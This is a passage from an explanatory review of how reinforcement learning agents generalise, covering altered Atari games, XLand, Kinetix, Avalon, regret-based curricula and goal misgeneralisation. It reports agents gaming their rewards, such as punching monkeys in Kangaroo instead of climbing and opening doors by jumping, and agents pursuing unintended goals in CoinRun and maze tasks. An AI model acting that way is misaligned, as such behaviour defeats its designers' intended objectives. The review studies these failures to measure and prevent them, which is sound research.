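| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
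| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
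| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers first subtract what random play earns in each version:

change = [(altered score − random play there) − (original score − random play there)] / |original score − random play there|

A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the altered game. In Pong, the change is −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

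Human scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and more modestly in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, so a new maze may not make a game easier. The researchers suggest that scores may have fallen because people were tired or had learned safe routes through the first maze. Every type of pixel-based agent did much worse in most of the altered games. Even IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games.

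The comparison between people and agents is uneven. People always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during it, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. They may also have known what to expect, because the sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped." With only eight or nine people per game, many of the averages are uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in nine of the 15 games.

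The participants were also beginners. In Boxing, they scored below random play in both versions, so their improvement there means very little. People adapted better to the changes but didn't always score higher. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score when the colours changed and still scored over seven times as much as the participants.

An agent that guides 31 chickens through moving traffic but only eight through stationary traffic has not learned to cross roads in general, regardless of how well people play.

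### Which agents coped best

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%. Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes. One agent that saw only the objects' shapes scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. Two agents that saw the screen with the background removed also did well against Pong's lazy enemy, scoring 12. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, and the object-based agents scored zero in Kangaroo without its dangers. This fits the modest advantage of object-centric agents in Crafter.

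IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference even in the altered games, but that reference comes from expert players of the original games, so the comparison doesn't show that IMPALA would beat experts at the altered ones. The average also combines scores of zero in several games with a rise from 3,543 to 240,218 in one version of Asterix. Random play also scores about nine times as much in that version, so points are evidently easier to earn there.

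It's unclear why IMPALA did better than the other pixel-based agents. Blüml and colleagues suggest its network design in one place and its training method in another. They also describe the PPO agents' network as simpler than IMPALA's in one place and similar to it in another. If the networks were similar, their design can hardly explain why PPO collapsed against the lazy enemy and IMPALA didn't.

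Kangaroo's zeros probably have a different cause from Pong's. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay there and punch. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' whole source of income. They had learned to do what the score rewarded, which wasn't what the game's designers had in mind, so a good part of the fault lies with the reward. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, SCoBots completed the level. (This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the training reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else.)

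The title of the 2025 study claims far more than its experiments can show. A footnote narrows "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task. The experiments tested game-playing agents that each trained on a single unmodified game, and none of the agents was a language model. The results support the narrower claim that a high score in one fixed game is poor evidence that such an agent can play a slightly different one.

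Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *JAXtari*, for which they rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. They tested PPO on 15 of the games, and its scores fell under most modifications, including some simplifications and some changes that only swapped the images of objects. They caution that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the objective or the best strategy. They recommend reporting results separately for visual changes, rule changes, new rewards and simplifications.

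### Training in the quiet version of a noisy game

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found cases where agents did better in an altered game after training elsewhere than after training in that game. Training in the altered game is the obvious way to prepare an agent for it, and is also how one obtains a reference agent. The effect's name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basics faster indoors, without wind, even if the match is outside.

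They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games and calculated the probability of every possible outcome of every move. They then added noise to these probabilities:

new probability of state j = (N × pⱼ + δⱼ) / (N + sum of all δ)

Here N is the number of possible states, pⱼ is the original probability of ending up in state j, and δⱼ is a random number drawn anew before each game from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. A move can then lead to a state that the rules normally forbid, such as Pac-Man suddenly appearing somewhere else. Negative δ's would make some probabilities negative, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles them. If negative probabilities count as zero, about 4% of moves have an arbitrary result at low noise and about 17% at high noise.

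Some agents trained in the noisy game and others in the noise-free game, but all were tested in the noisy one. Most used tabular methods, like the agents in Burning Forest. They trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck.

Across 60 versions of the games, there were several cases where agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained with it. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes. In Pac-Man, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained with teleporting ghosts when both were tested with teleporting ghosts. The effect was smaller in Pong, where the opponent's behaviour changed, but the paper is inconsistent about which behaviour the agents faced in training and which in the test.

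Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. For each pair of agents, they calculated the share of all the state-action pairs tried that only one of the two had tried. The agent trained without noise tended to do as well or better when this share was low, while the agent trained in the test version tended to do better when it was high, presumably because the other had never met some of the situations that mattered. But the reported correlations, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, have the wrong sign for this explanation, since they would mean that agents trained without noise did relatively better the more the exploration differed. This may be an error in the definition or the sign, but it makes the evidence less clear than the paper suggests.

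Similar exploration can explain why training without noise does no harm, but not why it helps. A likely reason is that this kind of noise hardly changes which action is best. If a move has a small probability ε of leading to an arbitrary state, then roughly

value of an action with noise = (1 − ε) × its value without noise + ε × average value of an arbitrary state

The last term is about the same for every action, so it barely changes their ranking. But the noise makes the ranking harder to learn, because a good move sometimes ends badly by chance. The agents also used a fixed learning rate of 0.05, so each stored value mostly reflects the last few dozen times the agent tried that action, and recent bad luck keeps distorting it.

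On this account, the benefit should disappear when the altered game requires a different strategy. An agent trained in ordinary Pong gains nothing from training without noise when the opponent stops moving. Agents trained with noise might also catch up given much more training or a shrinking learning rate. Bono and colleagues report consistent results for DQN in Pac-Man, but they list deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

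### What a reference agent can't show

A reference agent's score can therefore be lower than what is attainable, even when averaged over hundreds of agents, because the test world itself may be a bad place to learn. The Crafter agents that did better in the default world after training in a slightly easier one may be another example.

Agents can also learn poorly in easier worlds. In the first HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on altered games for 10 million frames and compared them with PPO agents trained on the original games and with a few human players.

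| Altered game | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the altered game | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing with one arm | 1.9 | 82.2 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 265 | 991 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Comparison with the reference agent shows a large transfer loss in Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the loss is zero because PPO never climbed far enough to find a reward. Without monkeys or barrels, a player earns nothing until it has climbed a long way. A zero loss would normally suggest that the agent had transferred perfectly or that the altered game offered no points, but the human scores rule out both.

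Human scores aren't an upper limit either, as the Boxing score shows. The safest estimate of the attainable score is the best one achieved in the test configuration by a person or by an agent trained either there or in an easier version. Training time is becoming less of an excuse for leaving out reference agents, because PPO can train for 100 million steps in JAXtari on one graphics processor in under an hour.

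## Training across very wide ranges of tasks

An agent trained on only one Atari game has no need to learn anything that would help it in another version of that game. The strongest evidence that model-free agents can generalise comes from training them on a very wide range of tasks, with different goals as well as different maps. These agents also needed a system that kept choosing tasks they were ready to learn from, and this selection makes their reward curves even harder to interpret.

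### How XLand generates tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a 3D simulation that the AI company DeepMind developed. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players.

The world is an arena of blocks and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Every player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

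Each player in the game has a goal, which a program assembles from about 200 simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or having the black cube on the red floor. A goal can require several conditions at once and offer alternatives. A player earns 1 point for every step on which it meets its goal, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker scores whenever it can see the hider, and the hider scores the rest of the time. With up to three alternatives of three conditions each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

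The agent has a first-person view and receives a description of its own goal. It doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it has to recognise from what it sees whether it is succeeding. It has a recurrent network and learns with V-MPO, a model-free algorithm.

### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

Many randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training system therefore tries out each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if:

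1. the agent rarely gets a high score;
2. the agent very probably beats the random player by some margin;
3. the random player doesn't do well.

Stooke and colleagues give example thresholds that would reject a task if the random player averaged 5 points or more, if the agent's lead fell below 2 points in any of the ten tries, or if the agent ever scored above 450. The agent never trains on tasks that are completely beyond it, because it must already beat random play.

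The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so the system adjusts them too. It trains a population of agents with different thresholds and occasionally replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, changing the copy's thresholds slightly.

Training ran for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving their goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to interact with objects. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps in 3.4 million different tasks.

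### Why average return misleads

Average return mostly reflects the tasks that offer the most points. Suppose the best possible return is 800 in one task and 20 in another. If an agent improves from 400 to 440 in the first task and falls from 20 to 0 in the second, its average rises from 210 to 220, even though it has become only slightly better at one task and can no longer do the other.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's return for each goal by an estimate of the best attainable return. The true best is unknown, so they use the highest score that a mixture of existing agents can guarantee against the least favourable co-players. This estimate works much like a reference agent's score, and it rises as better agents appear.

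An average of these normalised scores can still hide failures. An agent that scores 0.9 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest averages 0.81, so it ranks above an agent that scores 0.6 in every game.

To make such failures visible, the researchers sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and record the score at each of the 51 percentiles from 0 to 50. The score at the 10th percentile, for example, is the one the agent reaches or exceeds in about 90% of games. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more. Neither P nor Q is better by this standard, because Q leads at the low percentiles and P at the higher ones. The comparison leaves out percentiles above 50, so an agent gains nothing by excelling at a minority of games while failing at the others.

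### What the XLand agents could and couldn't do

The researchers tested their agents on 11,746 tasks with games and worlds kept out of training. Between the second and fifth generations, the share of these tasks in which the best agent earned any reward rose only from 91% to 95%. Its normalised score more than tripled at the 10th percentile, from 23% to 82%, and rose from 79% to 112% at the median.

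The normalised scores on the test set are relative to a fixed group of earlier agents, so a median of 112% doesn't mean that the agent played better than perfectly. A task counts towards the 95% if the agent earns even one point out of a possible 900, a threshold as low as the one Schraner used in MiniGrid. The remaining tasks were impossible even for people, for example because the agent had to make an opponent hold something.

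The final agent's results on another 42 hand-made tasks are better evidence. These tasks include hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which occurred in training, and the agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which never happened in the training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then froze the slab and walked up it. This may have been luck followed by quick recognition. DeepMind says such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently.

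The failures also show how the agent depended on its training. No training world had a place a player couldn't escape, and when a test world had a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lead a following player to a particular floor.

Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce agents like these. In a test of early training, agents with the full system earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained with neither task selection nor the special reward for achieving and undoing goals learned nothing useful. At a later stage, removing only task selection cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%.

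Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the final general agent on several hand-made tasks, training for 100 million steps, or about half an hour, on each. The fine-tuned copies averaged 77% of the 900-point maximum, compared with 39% for the general agent without further training and 9% for agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The general agent did much better than the agents trained from scratch, but its transfer loss of 38 percentage points against the fine-tuned copies shows that much higher scores were attainable.

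### Learning the rules during the episode

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended XLand so that agents also had to discover how a world works. The new version, XLand 2.0, has 25 billion task variants, which would take centuries to test. Its tasks include rules such as "if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears", and these rules are often hidden from the agent.

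Their agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt, so it can use what it has learned. During training it had between one and six attempts per task. Its weights stayed fixed in the tests, so any improvement from one attempt to the next came from memory. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent needs this kind of adjustment in an unfamiliar world.

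The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training generator and on 30 hand-made ones. They measured its scores against those of a strong reference agent, a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the generated tasks, and it kept improving up to 13 attempts, about twice as many as it had in training. On the hand-made tasks, its median score rose about as quickly as that of human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

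AdA failed at Spacer Tool, a task that people could solve. The task requires using one object to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. As with the chasm, the agent lacked a skill that its training had given it little or no chance to learn.

AdA also did much better when its training tasks were selected than when they were drawn uniformly at random. One version used a modified form of XLand's filter, and another used prioritised level replay, which keeps an archive of tasks where the agent seems to fall furthest short of its potential. A larger pool of tasks helped too, especially on the tasks where AdA did worst, as expected from the earlier results on numbers of training levels. Memory was just as important. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in this way, so the agent needed a network that can directly access its past experience.

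AdA is weaker evidence about model-free agents than the first XLand agent is. Bauer and colleagues describe its learning algorithm, Muesli, as model-based, because it learns to predict rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead. But Muesli's model doesn't predict what the agent will see, so it is less of a world model than DreamerV2's.

### Tens of millions of physics puzzles

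DeepMind has not published XLand's code, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments exactly. The group that created Craftax has since built an open alternative, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which uses standard PPO. *Kinetix* generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. These parts can form cars, walking robots, catapults and pinball tables.

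Their agents trained for 5 billion steps on a selection from tens of millions of random puzzles. To choose puzzles, the system estimates the agent's success rate p on each one and favours those with high

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and to 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The rule therefore removes impossible puzzles, but it also removes possible ones that the agent has not yet solved.

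The agent was tested on 74 hand-made puzzles in three sizes, without having trained on them. It solved most of the small puzzles and a smaller share of the medium ones. On the large puzzles, its success rose very slowly and sometimes fell. Matthews and colleagues suggest that more of the large random puzzles used in training are impossible, which leaves the agent with less to learn from. The generator could in principle have produced all the hand-made puzzles, so the test covers only unusual cases within the training range.

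A separate test showed more clearly what the agent had learned. The researchers fixed the blue target out of reach at the top of the screen, so the best the agent could do was move its green shape underneath. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, less well with a snake, and only somewhat better than chance with 2,000 random bodies.

Fine-tuning the general agent on a single large puzzle usually worked much better than training on that puzzle from scratch, though in one puzzle it was slower. In Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the target to gather enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away lowers its reward at first, and PPO agents trained only on this puzzle never reached the target in 1 billion steps. The general agent, which had not trained on Car-Ramp, reached the target in about 5% of attempts, and did so reliably after a little fine-tuning. Matthews and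 colleagues stress that this was exceptional and happened in only 2 of the 74 puzzles.

### Twenty survival tasks with one reward

XLand and Kinetix cover wide ranges of tasks, but neither is much like a survival world. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents a 3D survival world with fruit, prey, predators, cliffs and buildings. In every task, the reward is the change in the agent's energy, which rises when it eats and falls when a predator attacks it or it drops too far. The 20 tasks differ only in the worlds they use. To test climbing, for example, the generator puts food where the agent can reach it only by climbing.

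Sixteen basic tasks require one skill each, and four combined tasks require several in the same world. For comparison, 32 people played 1,000 test worlds in virtual reality, for about 215 hours in total. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the average person gets 1. The agents in the table trained only on the basic tasks.

| Task | PPO, 50 million steps | DreamerV2, 50 million | IMPALA, 50 million | IMPALA, 500 million |
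|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat nearby food | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Avoid a predator | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Climb | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Hunt | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Throw | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 16 basic tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Average of 4 combined tasks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Agents that did reasonably well at single skills almost never managed to combine them. Combining skills requires the combinatorial generalisation that Kirk and colleagues describe, and an open-ended survival world requires it constantly.

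Albrecht and colleagues also found that IMPALA agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on all 20. But both groups scored close to zero, so this is weak evidence about whether skills transfer. The climbing results are better evidence, because agents could not learn to climb when they trained on that task alone but partly learned it when they trained on other tasks too.

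An agent may score well without learning the intended skill. For example, agents learned to open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping instead of lifting it.

In Avalon, too, agents had to train on tasks of suitable difficulty. The generator made a task slightly harder after each success and slightly easier after each failure. Without this adjustment, IMPALA did no better than random play.

The agents in XLand trained for 400 times as many steps as those in the longest Avalon runs. More training might help the Avalon agents, but ten times as many steps raised IMPALA's average over all 20 tasks only from 0.20 to 0.23.

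### Regret-based environment design

These systems all need a way to tell which tasks are worth practising. Picking the tasks with the lowest return would fill the training with impossible ones. Regret-based environment design instead uses

regret = best possible return in a level − the agent's return there

Regret is the transfer loss measured against a perfect reference agent. It is 0 on an impossible level, because no policy could do better, and on a level the agent has mastered. If the best possible return is 1 and the agent averages 0.3, the regret is 0.7, so the agent can still improve.

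One common version, prioritised level replay, works roughly as follows:

1. Generate a random level and let the agent play it.
2. Estimate the agent's regret from the episode.
3. Add the level to an archive if its regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, and drop the level with the lowest.
4. Train the agent on levels from the archive and update their regret estimates.
5. Keep repeating this, so that levels leave the archive as the agent masters them.

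ACCEL, a later method, also makes small edits to levels in the archive, which gradually turns simple levels into complicated ones.

Regret is hard to estimate because nobody knows the best possible return in a complex level. A common substitute, positive value loss, takes the estimated advantage at each step of an episode, replaces negative values with 0 and averages the results. It is high when the agent did better than its value estimates predicted, which suggests that the agent is still learning.

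This substitute can be badly wrong. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 1, but the agent always gets 0 and predicts 0. Its true regret is 1, but every advantage is 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the agent appears to have nothing to learn from the level. Poor estimates may be one reason why neither prioritised level replay nor ACCEL did better than training on random levels in preliminary experiments in Kinetix.

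### Why the training curve can stay flat

If the mix of training configurations is fixed, a rising reward curve at least shows that the agent is getting better at that mix. If a system keeps changing the mix, the curve reflects changes in both the agent and its tasks. In the table's made-up example, the system always picks the kind of task that the agent solves half the time.

| Stage | Success on easy tasks | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Current training tasks | Training curve | Fixed test with equal shares |
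|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 10% | 0% | Easy | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 100% | 50% | 10% | Medium | 50% | 53% |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 50% | Hard | 50% | 83% |

The training curve stays at 50% while success on the fixed test more than quadruples. The curve could fall if the tasks' difficulty increased faster than the agent's skill, or rise without any improvement in the agent if the system switched to easier tasks.

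Kinetix is designed to favour levels that the agent solves about half the time, and XLand's filter removes tasks once the agent does well at them. A flat reward curve is therefore expected even when the agent is improving, but the curve would also be flat if the agent had stopped learning.

Plotting the difficulty of the training levels next to the return helps show whether easier levels explain a higher return. Liu and Chen (2026) do this in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn to navigate mazes. Their method, PATH, reached a higher training return than competing methods while sampling complex mazes, so easier levels are unlikely to explain the difference. Testing the agent regularly on a fixed set of held-out levels is more reliable.

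### Held-out results from 2025 and 2026

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) try to improve the estimate of regret. They start with positive value loss and add a separate network's error in predicting the next state of the world. They also favour levels that seem to help with other levels, judging by how much estimated regret falls elsewhere after the agent trains on a level. The extra network only helps to choose levels, and the agent still learns with PPO.

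After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate on 12 held-out mazes was 22% higher, in relative terms, than ACCEL's, and it used about 6% more computing time. At that point it also did at least as well as ACCEL did after 20,000 updates. TRACED's use of prediction error may be a weakness, because the error can be high when a world is random, even if there is nothing to learn. These mazes don't test this well because moving through them involves little chance.

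Cho and colleagues report TRACED's results at 10,000 updates because, in much longer runs, the performance of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after levelling off. A comparison of such methods at a single point in training can therefore depend on which point the researchers choose.

Liu and Chen's PATH trains agents on levels in an explicit order of difficulty. In the maze experiments, training starts in an empty room, and each new maze adds between one and five blocks to the previous one, up to 60. The agent moves on once its average return passes a threshold, and PATH abandons a series of mazes if the agent makes no progress. Later, PATH trains the agent more on levels with high estimated regret. The table shows the results after 20,000 updates.

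| Method | 1,000 random mazes solved | 10 difficult hand-made mazes solved | 1,000 random walking terrains solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 95.0% | not compared here | 1% |
| Prioritised level replay | 97.7% | about 80% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | about 80% | 4% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 98% | 11% |

The methods look almost equal on the random mazes because most of those mazes are easy. On the difficult mazes, prioritised level replay and ACCEL fail about one time in five, while PATH almost never fails. This result came from PATH's gradual increase in difficulty, not its regret estimates, because PATH was still in its early stage when the maze training ended.

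In the walking tasks, a two-legged robot has to cross terrain with gaps, stumps and stairs. On five kinds of difficult terrain commonly used for testing, PATH averaged about 90% on a scale where a return of −100 counts as 0% and 300 as 100%. On the 1,000 random terrains, its average return was 43, which is only 36% on that scale. The agent's score therefore depends heavily on which terrains are used to test it. Liu and Chen don't give reference scores for the random terrains, so it's unclear how many of the 89% that PATH failed to solve were possible to solve.

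All these methods use a numerical measure of an agent's performance to choose what it should practise next. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, instead show recordings of the agents to a language model that can interpret video. Their agents fight team battles in the strategy game StarCraft. After each round of training, the model receives one or more recordings, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task.

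In one case, the agents had won none of their battles. The recording showed them gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended more training on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Kinetix's rule would have dropped this task, because learnability is 0 when the agent never wins.

Pantè and colleagues also found that the method produced better training programmes than methods based on numerical scores and than the same method without the videos. These comparisons are stronger evidence than one successful recommendation, which could be luck. The comparison without videos is the more informative of the two because it suggests that the recordings contained useful information about the agents' progress that the win rate did not.

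## Agents that stay competent but pursue a different goal

An agent can do as well on held-out levels as it did in training, and do well on both, yet have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. This can happen whenever the two goals would earn the same reward in all of those levels.

### Two policies with the same reward curve

CoinRun, the platform game built to measure the generalisation gap, is a simple case. The coin always lies at the far right of the level and is the only source of reward. Imagine one policy that looks for the coin and goes to it, and another that runs to the right-hand end whether or not there is a coin. Both dodge the same obstacles and touch the same coin, so

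J(coin policy, c) = J(run-right policy, c) for every level c from the ordinary generator

PPO changes the network only in response to reward, and the reward is the same whether the policy is to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. Held-out levels don't distinguish the two policies either, because the coin is at the end there too. The policies behave differently only when someone moves the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent with an unintended goal.

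*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. Unlike in Kangaroo, the training reward is correct.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this failure. First, a stand-in goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Second, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has only memorised its levels will simply fail in new ones. Adding more levels of the same kind therefore prevents memorisation but not this failure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the stand-in goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

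### The moved coin

A 2021 experiment in CoinRun was among the first demonstrations of agents staying competent while pursuing a different goal. PPO agents without memory trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

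An agent can collect a coin by accident if the coin lies on its route, so the test needs a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than that it was seeking the coin.

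The agent's policy had learned to move right, rather than specifically to run to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times that it reached it. PPO trains a second output, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, giving its highest estimates just before it, where the coin used to be. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those estimates.

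A little variety in coin placement during training largely fixes the problem. Misgeneralisation fell greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level generalised to coins placed anywhere in the level.

The coin is worth 10 points, and an agent that ignores it still hits it in roughly 55% of the altered levels. Since only 2% of levels are altered, ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by about 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per episode. That difference is too small to notice on a reward curve, but it is enough to change what the agent learns.

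If the altered levels are much rarer, the loss in average return may be too small to matter in training, even though regret can be as high as 10 in each of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. Regret-based training can only help if the generator can produce levels in which the goals require different behaviour. For example, if the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that always runs right has no regret in any of them.

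### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents in detail. During training, the cheese had always been within the top-right 5 by 5 squares of mazes up to 25 by 25. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. They call the square where the routes split the "decision square".

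The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner. A logistic regression, the kind of model used on patch choices in ForageWorld, predicted whether it would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The regression used three distances, and the agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of them was greater:

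- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The distance to the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than a percentage point. In a discussion of this work, monte m posted a chart of 10,000 mazes that fits this result. The agent always found cheese inside the training region, and its success declined unevenly with distance outside it.

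The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting of the three, if its effect is real, because an agent that wanted cheese and disliked delay would respond only to the number of steps. But the straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.886), and in a fuller account of the statistics, Peli Grietzer reports that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. The effect of the number of steps is better established, because the agent was reliably less likely to turn towards the cheese when a maze was edited by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances.

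### The same training with a different random seed

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version to find out why. Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

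The agents' apparent preference for yellow was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one, so an agent can find a yellow line equally well through either channel. With a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

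Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent, however thoroughly, may therefore reveal little about another trained by the same procedure.

### Training on two goals in sequence

The agents in these experiments had one training goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young asked whether one could predict an agent's preferences from its whole training history.

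Their agents navigate random 8-by-8 mazes, which they see as 128-by-128-pixel images. Each maze contains a goal object that is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent gets 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 points for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. They trained 12 PPO agents for 3 million steps, one for each possible object. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in some mazes, an object that gives no reward, bringing the total to 298.

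Each test episode contained two objects. Adding a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of over 8 million episodes across all agents. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

The agents had mostly consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess rankings, where a larger difference in score means a more predictable winner. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

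Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to other diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

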